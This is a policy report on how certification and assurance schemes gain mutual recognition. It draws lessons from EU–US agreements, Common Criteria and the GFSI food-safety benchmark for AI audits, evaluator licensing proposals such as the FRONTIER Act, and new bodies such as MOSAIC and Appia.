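| Recreational craft | In operation from June 2000 until 2006 | The EU added rules that the annex did not cover |
| Electrical safety | Never in operation | The US regulator wanted to review European assessors itself |
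| Medical devices | Defunct by 2003 | Different views of risk and of who should control approval |
| Manufacture of medicines | Failed in its 1998 form; a revised version took effect in 2017 | The US regulator wanted to assess each European country |

Correia de Brito and colleagues, whose case study is the main source for these results, estimate that the working annexes covered about a fifth of the trade the negotiators intended to cover.

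Mutual recognition for electrical safety failed over who would review European assessors on site. The text apparently required OSHA, the American workplace regulator, to rely on European authorities for these reviews. OSHA insisted on doing its own, and from October 2000 it charged for them. The European Commission thought this violated the agreement. OSHA complained that the EU had passed on applications from 15 countries without much review, largely in languages other than English. It rejected several as incomplete or because of their language. Correia de Brito and colleagues think a cooperative joint committee could have solved such problems, but the two sides did not trust each other enough to run one.

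Medical products were harder still. The agreement had nine pages on recreational craft and 65 on medical devices. In the EU, makers of many low-risk devices could declare their own compliance, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) certified them all. American politicians also had doubts. European Sources Online recorded that in November 1997, after negotiators had reached a deal, Congress passed a law excluding some of the medical products the deal covered.

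For medicines, the 1998 annex gave the FDA three years to decide whether European inspection systems were equivalent to its own. The FDA wanted to examine each country's laws and practices, and to train and inspect alongside its officials, but complained that it had received too little money for the work. The annex never took effect in that form, and the two sides revised it. The new version came into force in November 2017, and by July 2019 the FDA had recognised the inspectorates of every EU member state for human medicines. Recognition was therefore possible in a heavily regulated sector, but it took about two decades and required a country-by-country assessment that didn't fit the original timetable.

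The *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) from TACD, a transatlantic alliance of consumer organisations, argued that such agreements should never apply in sensitive sectors involving public health, safety or the environment. Applied to AI, this rule would exclude most of the assessments that matter. The later success with medicines suggests that a blanket ban goes too far, though the medicines case also supports TACD's worry about trade negotiators granting recognition before regulators have done the checking.

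The recreational craft annex failed for a more ordinary reason than bad faith or lost trust. It covered boat safety, and it worked until the EU revised its rules to cover noise and emissions. The agreement did not change to match, so American assessors had no recognition for the new requirements. An agreement on AI could become outdated sooner, because AI rules change faster than rules for boats.

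Even the successes were smaller than they looked. As the telecommunications annex took effect, the EU began to let suppliers of telecommunications equipment declare their own compliance, so American exporters had less need of a recognised assessor. Many large exporters had arranged foreign certification through subcontractors for years and saw no reason to switch. The agreement was most useful to newcomers. Correia de Brito and colleagues note that, ironically, such agreements work best in lightly regulated markets, which need them least.

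In 2004, after similar trouble with Canada over medical devices, the Commission concluded that new agreements of this type were not worth negotiating unless the two sides had first aligned their rules.

### Why the Common Criteria countries narrowed what they accept

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory examines the product, and a national body issues a certificate with an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7, which indicates how deeply the product was examined. Under an arrangement from May 2000, member countries accepted one another's certificates up to level 4.

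They narrowed this in September 2014. Members now accept certificates up to level 2 and those based on a "collaborative protection profile", according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. (This BSI is Germany's cybersecurity office, not the British certification body.) A collaborative profile, written by experts from several countries, sets out security requirements for one type of product, such as network equipment. A product can still be evaluated at level 4 without such a profile, but the other members need only accept the parts of the evaluation that belong to level 2.

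The members' reasons concerned comparability. In a 2012 statement on the arrangement's future, they said they wanted evaluation results that were comparable, reproducible and cost-effective. At level 2, evaluators mostly check documents and test the product from outside. At level 4, they also study its detailed design and some of its source code. This takes more judgement, so two laboratories can do quite different work and report the same level. A shared profile reduces the difference by specifying what evaluators should examine in a given type of product.

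A smaller group of European countries continued to accept certificates at higher assurance levels from one another, especially for smart cards. Countries could also join the wider arrangement to accept certificates without issuing any. Cyprus did this in August 2025 as a "certificate consuming" participant, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Many countries without their own AI testing institute could use a similar arrangement.

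The narrower arrangement worked because its members promised less and could do what they promised, whereas several of the EU–US annexes went unused for years.

A deep AI audit would face the same difficulty as a level 4 evaluation. The lightest audits on Brundage and colleagues' scale rest mainly on tests that others can repeat if they have access to the same version. Deeper audits can reveal more, but they depend on which interviews and records the auditors choose, which makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether another team would have reached the same conclusion. Wide recognition may therefore be realistic only for standardised tests, and recognition of deeper audits may have to be limited to a few parties who have worked together.

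### What exists for AI so far

Crosswalks are easy to find. In October 2023 NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published one between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI Verify. NIST also hosts one between its framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and Singapore has mapped AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001. A company that uses any of the three can therefore find related clauses in the other two.

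Results under AI Verify, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 aren't interchangeable, because only ISO/IEC 42001 leads to certification. A more useful next step would be for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors to accept AI Verify test reports as evidence that a company tests its systems. Chaining crosswalks is also risky for companies. If a clause in AI Verify roughly matches one in NIST's framework, and that one roughly matches a clause in ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Verify and ISO/IEC 42001 clauses may still have little in common.

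Government AI institutes have moved closer to accepting one another's test results. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. An international network of such institutes, launched that November, has run exercises in which members from several countries test the same models and compare methods. These exercises have included tests in different languages and tests of AI agents.

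These exercises resemble the joint inspections that the FDA wanted before it would recognise European inspectors. They don't oblige any institute to accept another's findings or to skip its own tests. If two institutes give the same model the same test and get different scores, they can look for the setting, prompt or scoring rule that caused the difference and specify it in the method. It would be premature to agree to accept each other's results until they can do this reliably.

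The EU's AI Act provides for the next form, accepting certificates that foreign bodies issue under one's own rules. Under Article 39, assessment bodies from a non-EU country may do the work of notified bodies, the EU's own outside assessors, if the EU has an agreement with that country. The European Commission's *Article 39* requires them to meet the Act's conditions for notified bodies or to "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". An American body with this status would assess an AI system against European rules, and a certificate issued under American rules would still not count.

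*Recital 127*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, calls on the European Commission to pursue such agreements. None appears to cover the Act yet, but the EU can build on its older mutual recognition agreements. In 2023 the Commission listed seven, with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States.

Switzerland may be the first serious test. On 2 March 2026 it signed a package with the EU that includes an update of their agreement on product certificates. The agreement covers 20 product sectors, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). The update had not yet taken effect when MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026), a notice from the medical technology industry's association, reported the signing. Swiss bodies can assess many Swiss products for the EU market, but *Artificial intelligence an update*,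 from the legal news service Mondaq, warned that the existing agreement does not extend to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A Swiss machine with an AI safety component could therefore have a recognised certificate for its mechanical parts and still need a separate assessment for the AI, the same kind of gap that ended the recreational craft annex.

An agreement under Article 39 would help relatively few companies, because most providers of Annex III systems assess those systems themselves. Recognition would matter mainly for some biometric systems and for AI inside products such as medical devices. As Jacobs and colleagues explain, AI inside products generally goes through the assessment procedure of the relevant product law, with the AI requirements added, so a useful agreement would have to cover both that law and the AI Act.

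### Matching the form to the situation

Parties can combine forms and move to a stronger one as they gain experience. In the example, the bank wants a different kind of evidence than the hospital and the retailer do, so the most it can offer them is a crosswalk and some shared documents. The hospital and the retailer could start by accepting the results of individual security tests. If those tests prove comparable, the two would have reason to benchmark HITRUST's certification and AIUC-1.

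| Situation | Suitable form | Check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| The schemes assess different things, or one issues no certificate | Crosswalk | That nobody treats a matching row as a pass |
| Both parties need the same test but want to make their own decisions | Acceptance of test results | That the method, model version and settings match |
| Each party wants to keep its own rules, and competent assessors exist elsewhere | Acceptance of certificates against one's own rules | That the regulators who must accept the certificates agreed in advance, and that someone will update the agreement when rules change |
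| Several schemes assess the same kind of thing in similar depth | Benchmarking | That the floor is high enough for the buyers who will rely on it |
| The rules differ, but both parties can measure the protection they give | Equivalence | That enforcement is as good as the written rules |
| The parties already agree on the requirements, and these change slowly | A single harmonised standard | That assessors apply it in the same way |
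| The assessors are unfamiliar, whatever the form | Accreditation in addition | That the accreditor's recognition covers this particular standard |
| The assessment relies heavily on judgement | Automatic acceptance of the repeatable tests only | That parties who accept more have worked together |

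## Choosing who decides which schemes are recognised

A recognition body sets the minimum standard that schemes must meet, so whoever owns it influences how strict every recognised scheme must be. The owner can be the buyers who rely on certificates, the industry whose products auditors assess, or a public authority. In food safety, large retailers set up the main recognition body, and governments made limited use of private certification while keeping their own powers. For AI, no organisation yet decides which schemes meet a common benchmark. Two new organisations do related work, and members of the US Congress have proposed licences for evaluators.

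### What to ask of a recognition body

Suppose the hospital group and the retailer from the earlier example want someone to compare HITRUST's certification with AIUC-1. They need a body that gains nothing from either outcome and whose staff can tell when a test plan omits an important attack. The body has to update its benchmark as AI agents change, and its income shouldn't depend on approving schemes. Buyers or regulators also have to act on its refusals, so that a scheme it rejects loses business.

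The three kinds of owner tend to do well on different points:

| | Buyers | The assessed industry | A public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Want safe products, but may favour a scheme they already use | Gains from a low floor | No commercial stake, but open to political pressure |
| Expertise | Know how they use a product, often less about how it works | Knows the technology best | Has to hire experts or borrow them from industry |
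| Speed | Quick once the largest buyers agree | Quick until a rule would hurt a powerful member | Has to wait for legislation and consultation |
| Funding | From companies that lose money when products fail | From members who can threaten to leave | From a budget that the legislature can cut |
| Power to refuse | Strong if buyers turn the certificates down | Weak unless buyers or regulators follow its decisions | Strong where the law provides for it |

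### How food retailers came to run one

Legal liability gave British supermarkets a reason to check their suppliers. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, a court could convict a company over unsafe food without proof of fault, unless the company had taken all reasonable precautions. According to Verbruggen (2020) in *Private food safety standards, private law, and the EU*, the usual account is that large British retailers responded by writing their own standards, and retailers elsewhere in Europe soon followed.

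The 1990s also brought BSE (mad cow disease) in beef, salmonella in eggs and dioxins in various foods. In 1999 the EU extended strict product liability to farm produce. A supermarket that sold apples under its own label now counted as their producer and could owe compensation for harm even if it had been careful. Each retailer had reason to check its suppliers more closely, but a supplier with several large customers then faced several audits.

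Leading retailers founded the Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI) in May 2000. The Government of Manitoba's *Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI)*, a guide for food companies, attributes this to more food safety problems, more demand for safe food, disagreement about standards and the growing burden of audits on suppliers. A group of retailers wrote the first benchmark in 2001. GFSI explains that the benchmark is not a food safety standard and that auditors cannot certify a company against it.

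The benchmark alone did not end the duplication. Eight large retailers (Walmart, Carrefour, Tesco, ICA, Metro, Migros, Ahold and Delhaize) did not agree to accept any benchmarked scheme until 2007. Recognised schemes were already common by then. Verbruggen cites a 2006 survey of managers at leading supermarkets, in which an estimated 75% to 99% of their food supplies had such certification. The 2007 agreement added choice by letting a supplier pick one scheme for all eight retailers.

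The Consumer Goods Forum, an association of retailers and manufacturers, coordinates GFSI, so GFSI is not purely a buyers' organisation. A manufacturer buys ingredients and sells finished food, so it relies on its suppliers' certificates and has to earn its own. It benefits from strict audits of its suppliers and cheap audits of its own factories.

### Why recognition stuck, and where it didn't

Supermarkets could enforce recognition through their supply contracts. Verbruggen traces a chain of agreements in which the scheme owner licenses a certification body, the certification body sells its services to a supplier, and the retailer's contract obliges the supplier to hold the certificate. Some contracts also oblige suppliers to demand certification from their own suppliers, so a farm that has never dealt with Tesco may need a certificate to sell to a Tesco supplier. The retailer seldom has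 to go to court, because it can check for a certificate and buy from someone else if there isn't one.

A scheme that GFSI turned down was therefore of little use to a company that wanted to sell to the big chains. By 2018 GFSI had recognised 14 private standards. By its own count, 77,000 factories and 150,000 farms in more than 160 countries used them.

Retailers' power also limited what GFSI could achieve. Its slogan was "once certified, accepted everywhere", but it could not make its own supporters accept every scheme it recognised. GFSI recognised both the BRC and IFS standards, yet Verbruggen found that most British retailers accepted only BRC, while German retailers frequently required IFS. A supplier with customers in both countries could still need two certificates for the same factory.

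A recognition body can decide that a scheme meets the benchmark, but each buyer decides whether to accept the certificate. A group of AI buyers could reduce this uncertainty by signing a commitment, before benchmarking starts, to accept certificates from recognised schemes, with any exceptions listed. If the hospital group already knows that it will insist on HITRUST whatever the comparison shows, it should tell AIUC-1's owner before the owner pays to apply.

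### Who had no say

Producers and small firms had to follow rules that their largest customers wrote. Verbruggen describes critics' complaint that a select group of big retailers and processors developed the private standards, with little opportunity for suppliers, certification bodies or consumer groups to take part. Suppliers also paid for certification, which was hardest on small companies and on producers in developing countries, who could lose access to a market if they couldn't afford it.

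In 2005 a delegate of St Vincent and the Grenadines told a World Trade Organization committee that GLOBALGAP, a retailer-backed scheme for farms, restricted the country's banana exports to the EU, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *The Battle between Public and Private Food Safety Standards*. The European Commission had concluded in 2002 that GLOBALGAP lacked an open, documented consultation and failed to meet ISO's guidelines on participation. These complaints were more about individual schemes than about the Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI). But GFSI's recognition helps to decide which schemes suppliers have to use, so it has some responsibility for how those schemes are written.

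The uncertain benefit to consumers strengthens the critics' case. Both Verbruggen and the Yale Journal on Regulation report little or no evidence that private standards have made food safer. The standards may still have worked, since it is hard to isolate the effect of one standard on food poisoning. But small producers bore a definite cost for a benefit that nobody had measured.

GFSI replied through its 2017 benchmark requirements, which required scheme owners to consult stakeholders extensively and consider their comments. Owners also had to either develop their standards with technically competent representatives of the people directly affected or submit the standards to those representatives for formal review. An owner could therefore write the whole standard first and invite suppliers to comment afterwards. The requirement also covered how schemes were written, and did not by itself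 give a banana grower a vote on which schemes GFSI recognised.

Verbruggen thinks such bodies will open up only so far, because companies that pay for a system and carry the legal and reputational risk if it fails are unlikely to hand control to others who don't. This fairly describes the retailers' position, but suppliers carry costs too. In the AI example, a small developer would pay for the assessment and patients would suffer if the agent leaked their records, but neither would have a seat on a body that hospitals and retailers ran for themselves.

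GFSI has been more responsive to governments. After the European Commission and national authorities pressed the industry about auditors' skills, GFSI added detailed requirements on their training and experience. So a public authority can influence a private recognition body without owning it, particularly if the body wants the authority to rely on its work.

### How governments used private certification and kept their authority

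The Dutch food safety authority, NVWA, decides for itself which private schemes it trusts. Its criteria, published in 2014 and revised in 2017, require accredited auditors, both announced and unannounced audits, and sanctions for auditors who perform badly. Scheme owners must also share audit results with NVWA and let it check the auditors' work. Companies in an accepted scheme typically get fewer official inspections, but they must still obey the law, and NVWA can still inspect them.

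GFSI recognition did not automatically lead to recognition by NVWA. According to Verbruggen, 22 schemes had applied to NVWA by 2017 and it had recognised five in 2018, three of which also had GFSI recognition. Some of the other applicants may still have been under review, so the figures don't show how many NVWA refused. Other European authorities also use private schemes. In a 2015 survey, ten national authorities took companies' membership into account when planning inspections, and the difficulty they mentioned most was the schemes' reliability.

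The United States chose a narrower arrangement. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 authorised a voluntary programme under which accredited outside certifiers audit foreign food facilities, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finished the rules in 2015. The certificates these auditors issue have only two uses. Importers can present one to qualify for a programme that offers faster review and entry, and in specific circumstances the FDA can require one before it admits a food that might be harmful.

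The certifiers must prove their competence, but they are not agents of the FDA, and the companies that want certificates pay them. The conflict of interest found in ordinary certification therefore remains, although the certificates' limited uses reduce the damage a lax certifier could do. Certifiers provide evidence, and the FDA still decides what may enter the country. The programme approves certifiers, not private standards such as GLOBALGAP.

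Both governments relied on private work, but NVWA judges whole schemes and uses the results to plan its inspections, while the FDA's programme covers the people who do the checking. An AI regulator could copy either model. The Dutch one needs more staff, because someone has to study and monitor each scheme, but it gives suppliers a reason to choose a good scheme.

### MOSAIC

MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) brings together organisations that write guidance on AI security. It began on 21 April 2026 at an invitation-only meeting near Washington. The SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) lists NIST, the software-security group OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Coalition for Secure AI among the participants. In August, Zenity counted all four among seven initiatives on agent security and found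 that no working group connected the ones outside China. That finding needs a correction, unless Zenity was looking for something more formal than MOSAIC.

MOSAIC is deliberately informal. The participants decided to share their plans, coordinate on the code-hosting site GitHub and agree on common definitions of words such as "safety", "security" and "risk". The Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) also promised practical guidance and said work on terminology would come first.

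Rob van der Veer, who led the founding meeting, told OWASP's board in *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP* (2026) that at worst MOSAIC would be a standardised map of a few initiatives and a list of issues to settle. At best, many organisations would reach "one voice". Although MOSAIC was meant to reduce duplication, he worried that another participant might start a rival online repository, so he asked the board to speed up approval of the project's own.

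The project's early output was modest. The OWASP AI Exchange, the group that convened the meeting, introduced a taxonomy that links terms and controls across standards, much like a crosswalk, and a test version is online. As of June 2026, the project's public repository, OWASP's *MOSAIC*, had no published releases. A repository for discussion may not need any, so their absence is weak evidence of how much work the participants were doing.

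MOSAIC does not claim to recognise schemes, and it has little power to refuse one. According to its website, participants stay "fully independent". If most of them thought that STAR for AI, the Cloud Security Alliance's scheme, had weak requirements, the Alliance could ignore their objections. Turning MOSAIC into a recognition body would also mean asking the Alliance to help judge its own scheme and those of its competitors. MOSAIC is more useful as a place to agree on vocabulary, which any future benchmark will need.

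### The Appia Foundation

The Appia Foundation comes closer to benchmarking because it writes criteria that an assessor could check. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced Appia on 17 June. Appia's specifications have two layers. One states what existing standards and laws require of an AI system or its provider, and the other explains how to assess compliance. For example, if a standard requires a developer to manage risk throughout a system's life, a specification would describe the evidence that shows the developer has done so. The specifications should also let companies reuse evidence from their suppliers.

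Thirteen companies founded it. The Appia Foundation groups them by role:

| Role | Founding members |
|---|---|
| Use AI in their products or operations | Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric, Siemens |
| Provide models, platforms or computing | Arm, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Test, assess or certify AI | Naaia, Nemko |
| Insure AI | Armilla AI |

This group is broader than the retailers behind GFSI, and it includes companies that the specifications would apply to. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft know a great deal about testing models, and it would be foolish to write test criteria without such companies, but they would also save money if the criteria were easy to meet. The six industrial users have mixed interests. Siemens, for example, needs reliable AI from its suppliers but also sells products that contain AI, which puts it in a similar position to the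 food manufacturers in the Consumer Goods Forum.

The insurer has a clearer reason to want strict criteria, because it pays when an insured system fails. Dawson (2026), in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*, recalls that fire insurers supported the founding of Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, in 1894. He doubts that one test could suit every sector, so he wants a common basis for comparing several assessments and certifications, which is essentially benchmarking. Armilla would also gain from a larger market for certified and insurable AI, but an insurer that accepted worthless certificates would soon lose money on claims.

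At its launch, Appia had published only a white paper, and members were still drafting the specifications. Nemko Digital (2026) described a roadmap that scheduled the full white paper and detailed specifications for August.

Appia does not claim to recognise schemes or to have any regulatory authority, so for now it can't refuse recognition to anyone. Meeting its specifications is a technical result, and the relevant law determines whether that result satisfies a legal duty. Other organisations can build schemes from the specifications, and Appia's steering committee has yet to decide whether Appia will develop or own any itself. If the committee did take on recognition, companies whose products need certificates could help decide how demanding those certificates should be, and Nemko could help choose among schemes that it might want to sell audits for.

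Appia's members write the specifications in working groups open to all members. Appia also plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society. The board would let outsiders advise Appia, but advice would give them less influence than a vote, and GFSI's critics made the same objection to consultation.

OpenAI, one of Appia's founders, seems to expect governments to decide on recognition. Its paper *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia as a source of reusable evidence for outside assessors. It also calls for a network of national institutions, such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to develop shared methods and "recognize trusted evidence". Appia would then supply the criteria and leave the decision to public bodies, which would avoid much of the conflict of interest. The criteria would still shape the decision,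 so public bodies would need enough expertise to reject weak criteria.

### Who would approve evaluators in the United States

The most detailed American proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have the government license evaluators. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Lori Trahan and others proposed the original version on 23 July 2026. Under the text from that week, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license "independent verification organizations" to assess how well developers control catastrophic risks.

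Only the largest developers would need a licensed evaluator. These are companies that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Developers above a lower threshold would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. The auditor would need proven competence but no licence, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other.

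An applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its proposed tests, metrics and methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. The under secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. Expert panels on particular risks would advise on granting and revoking licences. An evaluator could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

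Licensing on these terms would amount to benchmarking, because each applicant would propose its own methods and the under secretary would have to judge whether quite different plans were all good enough. The benchmark is vague, however. The July text calls risk mitigation acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two careful evaluators could agree on everything they measured and still disagree about whether the mitigation was acceptable, because one expected larger benefits.

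The independence rule would probably exclude a body like Appia from holding a licence, given who its members are. An independent evaluator could still use Appia's specifications in its plan. That would bring in the industry's expertise without letting the industry choose the evaluators, if the expert panels checked the specifications as carefully as the rest of the plan.

The bill's sponsors also changed who would do the licensing. Under the bill's forerunner, as summarised in Rep. Trahan's office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, CAISI would have run the licensing and received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The July bill did not mention CAISI. As *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the new under secretary without Senate confirmation, unlike the department's other under secretaries. The article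 attributes this to a quirk of naming, because the secretary would also have appointed CAISI's director under the earlier draft. Even so, an official who owes the job to one politician may find it hard to refuse a politically connected evaluator.

By December there were more proposals to choose from. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. SAFE would put the government's own evaluators inside AI companies, while the other two would rely on independent organisations.

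*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that evaluators would need no licence under a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic has an interest in how evaluators are regulated because it builds the models they would assess.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | Who controls the evaluators |
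|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Independent organisations, for the largest developers | An under secretary of commerce, through licences |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | A new Commerce Department regulator would set up the evaluation system |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A new Commerce Department regulator would set up the evaluation system |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff | The government itself |
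| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators without a licence | No licensing authority |

Using government evaluators avoids having to choose among private ones, and developers can't switch evaluators if they dislike the findings. But governments need to pay salaries that compete with those at AI companies to hire evaluators with comparable skills. Licensed private evaluators could bring in more people and methods. A supporter of the FRONTIER Act quoted by Capitol Releases wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes. That accountability depends on the licensor learning about bad outcomes, and for catastrophic risks it would be far better to identify poor evaluators before a catastrophe happens.

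Whoever approves the evaluators will need criteria for judging them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, warns that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that do not exist yet. Brundage and colleagues found that light audits are already possible. Licensing an evaluator for deeper work, however, would partly rest on the expectation that methods still in development will succeed.

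None of these proposals is law, and developers may have to hire auditors before anyone is responsible for approving those auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act now, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

### Dividing the work

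Who should decide which schemes are recognised depends largely on who suffers when a certificate is wrong. Food retailers had good reason to refuse weak schemes because they could face prosecution, lawsuits and lost customers. A hospital that relies on an AI agent is in a similar position if the agent leaks patients' records. But if a frontier model helps someone build a biological weapon, most of the victims will have had no contract with the developer or its customers. Buyers have much less reason to pay for strictness in that case, so a public authority should have the final say.

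For ordinary AI products, a group of large buyers could start sooner. Hospitals, banks and retailers could jointly compare HITRUST's certification and AIUC-1, with developers and auditors as non-voting advisers. The buyers would have to agree in advance to accept the schemes that pass and publish their reasons for refusing the others. To avoid GFSI's early mistakes, they should also give votes to small suppliers and to representatives of patients and customers. A government could join as a buyer long before it passes a law, and a large public purchaser that refused a certificate would get the scheme owner's attention.

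## Writing the benchmark and testing schemes against it

Buyers who want to jointly recognise AI assurance schemes need a written benchmark and a procedure for testing each scheme against it. GFSI has published both for food, and its current benchmark, version 2024, has been open to applicants since November 2025. Much of the benchmark would suit AI schemes, but a few of its rules would exclude nearly all of them.

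### From application to decision

In its process handbook, GFSI (2024) allows 12 months from the signing of a contract to the decision. The handbook gives a typical time for most steps:

| Step | Documents | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Form with proof of eligibility, and a fee | 2 weeks for GFSI to review it |
| Contract | Signed agreement and work plan | About 3 weeks |
| Self-assessment | Forms that answer every clause, with evidence | 3 months |
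| Desk review | Ratings and comments, then a corrected self-assessment | About 9 weeks |
| Office visit | Signed list of findings, followed by a report | 1.5 to 3 days |
| Corrective action | Plan that explains the cause of each finding | 15 working days, or 20 at most |
| Public consultation | Assessment report and self-assessments | 4 weeks |
| Completion | Proof that the corrections are in place, and a final report | About 3 months |
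| Decision | Recommendation to GFSI's steering committee | 2 weeks |

These times and the smaller steps between them add up to slightly more than a year. The committee can extend the deadline, for instance when GFSI is short of staff.

To be eligible, a scheme owner must be a legal entity other than a certification body or a group of them. It must send letters of support from at least three companies that make, sell or serve food and use the scheme or plan to. It must also show that it has contracts with certification bodies, preferably two, and that an internationally recognised accreditation body accredits auditors for the scheme. The entry fee is €1,800, which GFSI keeps if it rejects the application (GFSI, 2025).

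The letters are evidence of demand for the scheme but not of its quality. A manufacturer that already holds the certificate can write one, so a lenient scheme should have little trouble getting three. The rule on the number of certification bodies caused more argument. GFSI's working group considered accepting schemes with only one but noted that this risked a monopoly, and accreditation bodies asked GFSI to keep the minimum at two. GFSI (2024) recorded that it agreed, but the final criterion is worded as "preferentially" two.

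GFSI has also made it easier for new schemes to apply. According to its summary of changes (GFSI, 2024), scheme owners no longer need a year of operation or ten valid certificates for each type of food business they want recognition for. This helps competition, but reviewers may now have few finished audits to examine.

The self-assessment is the most laborious step. For every requirement, the owner explains how its scheme meets it, cites the exact page and clause of the scheme's rules, and attaches evidence. A reviewer appointed by GFSI, called the benchmark leader, then rates each answer as aligned, partly aligned or not aligned. If the scheme would need a major rewrite, the reviewer can recommend skipping the office visit and sending the case straight to a decision.

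During the office visit, the reviewer checks whether the scheme owner follows its own rules. The reviewer picks audit files from different countries and certification bodies and checks how long each audit took and whether the auditor was qualified for that kind of food. If a certification body skipped something, the owner has to find out why, tell its certification bodies to correct it, and show that the one at fault did so. The procedure doesn't include a visit to a certified factory, so a careless audit could pass if its file looks complete.

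GFSI cannot publish the assessment report until the owner approves it, and the owner can ask for changes. This weakens the public consultation, but outsiders still see the clause-by-clause answers, and the owner has to respond to their comments.

Every finding must be closed before the case reaches the steering committee. The committee tries to reach consensus, and if it can't, it needs 75% of the votes of a quorum. It can only recognise or reject the scheme, and the owner of a rejected scheme has 30 working days to appeal. Recognised schemes go through yearly monitoring.

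Some of these details may have changed. In November 2025, GFSI put its handbook on hold after criticism from users (GFSI, 2025), and it later published replacement guidance. The benchmark's clauses stayed in force throughout.

### Why half of the benchmark is about auditors

One half of the benchmark covers what a scheme must require of a food business. The business needs a system for finding and controlling hazards, based on the international Codex principles of food hygiene. It must assess and control the risk that allergens will spread from one product to another. It must also check that its cleaning works and have a documented procedure for changes that could affect safety.

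The other half covers how the owner runs the scheme and controls the auditors. GFSI's *Benchmark Requirements Implementation Handbook* (2024) lists these clauses among many others:

- The scheme owner does not certify anyone against its own scheme or sell advice on how to pass (clauses 1.3 and 1.4).
- The owner monitors each certification body's performance, and checks more closely where the risk is higher (3.10).
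- An auditor has worked full-time in food safety for at least two years (4.8).
- A new auditor passes an assessment on at least three audits, including one with an observer present (4.10).
- A food processor gets at least one unannounced audit every three years (5.6).
- An audit of a food processor normally lasts at least two days (5.8).
- Certification bodies have rules for rotating auditors (5.12).

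An imaginary factory illustrates what the second group adds. It makes peanut biscuits in the morning and plain ones on the same line in the afternoon. Two schemes audit it against an identically worded clause on allergens. One scheme sends an auditor who used to run a bakery. She arrives unannounced, stays for two days, watches the staff clean the line at midday and finds peanut dust under a conveyor. The other sends an auditor who has never worked in a factory. He makes an appointment, spends a morning reading the allergen plan and leaves before the changeover. Because the plan is excellent, this scheme certifies the factory.

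A benchmark that compared only the food requirements would rate these schemes as equal. GFSI depends heavily on the auditing half of its benchmark because many of its food requirements are general. For example, it asks for "suitable" protective clothing and leaves the scheme owner and the auditor to decide what is suitable. GFSI gives no detailed guidance on the food requirements because it believes it should not dictate how a site meets them.

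Good auditing can't make up for a weak standard either. If a scheme's standard never mentioned allergens, an experienced auditor might notice peanut dust but have no clause to record it under.

### A single floor or several levels

GFSI gives the same recognition to a scheme that barely meets its benchmark and one that far exceeds it. This keeps things simple for buyers but gives scheme owners no reward for doing more. Schemes may still grade the companies they certify if they explain their grading publicly (clause 2.2).

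A benchmark with levels would give buyers more information. For instance, the four levels Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier AI audits distinguish a few weeks of testing from an examination of company records. But each level needs its own clauses and review, and buyers have to know which level they need. A purchasing department that doesn't know will probably ask for the lowest level, because more suppliers have it, or the highest, because it sounds safest.

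For the customer-service agent in the earlier examples, starting with a floor seems better than starting with several levels. The hospital, the bank and the retailer want one list of acceptable certificates, and there are too few comparable schemes to fill several levels. The recognition body can still publish how deeply each scheme's auditors investigate, so that the hospital can ask for more than the floor.

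### Prescribed practices or outcomes

A clause can require a practice or an outcome, and GFSI uses both kinds. It requires farms to have a fence and controlled entry points, which is a practice, and anyone can see whether the fence is there. Its requirement to keep animal waste out of watercourses is closer to an outcome. A farmer can meet it in several ways, but the auditor has to judge whether the chosen way works.

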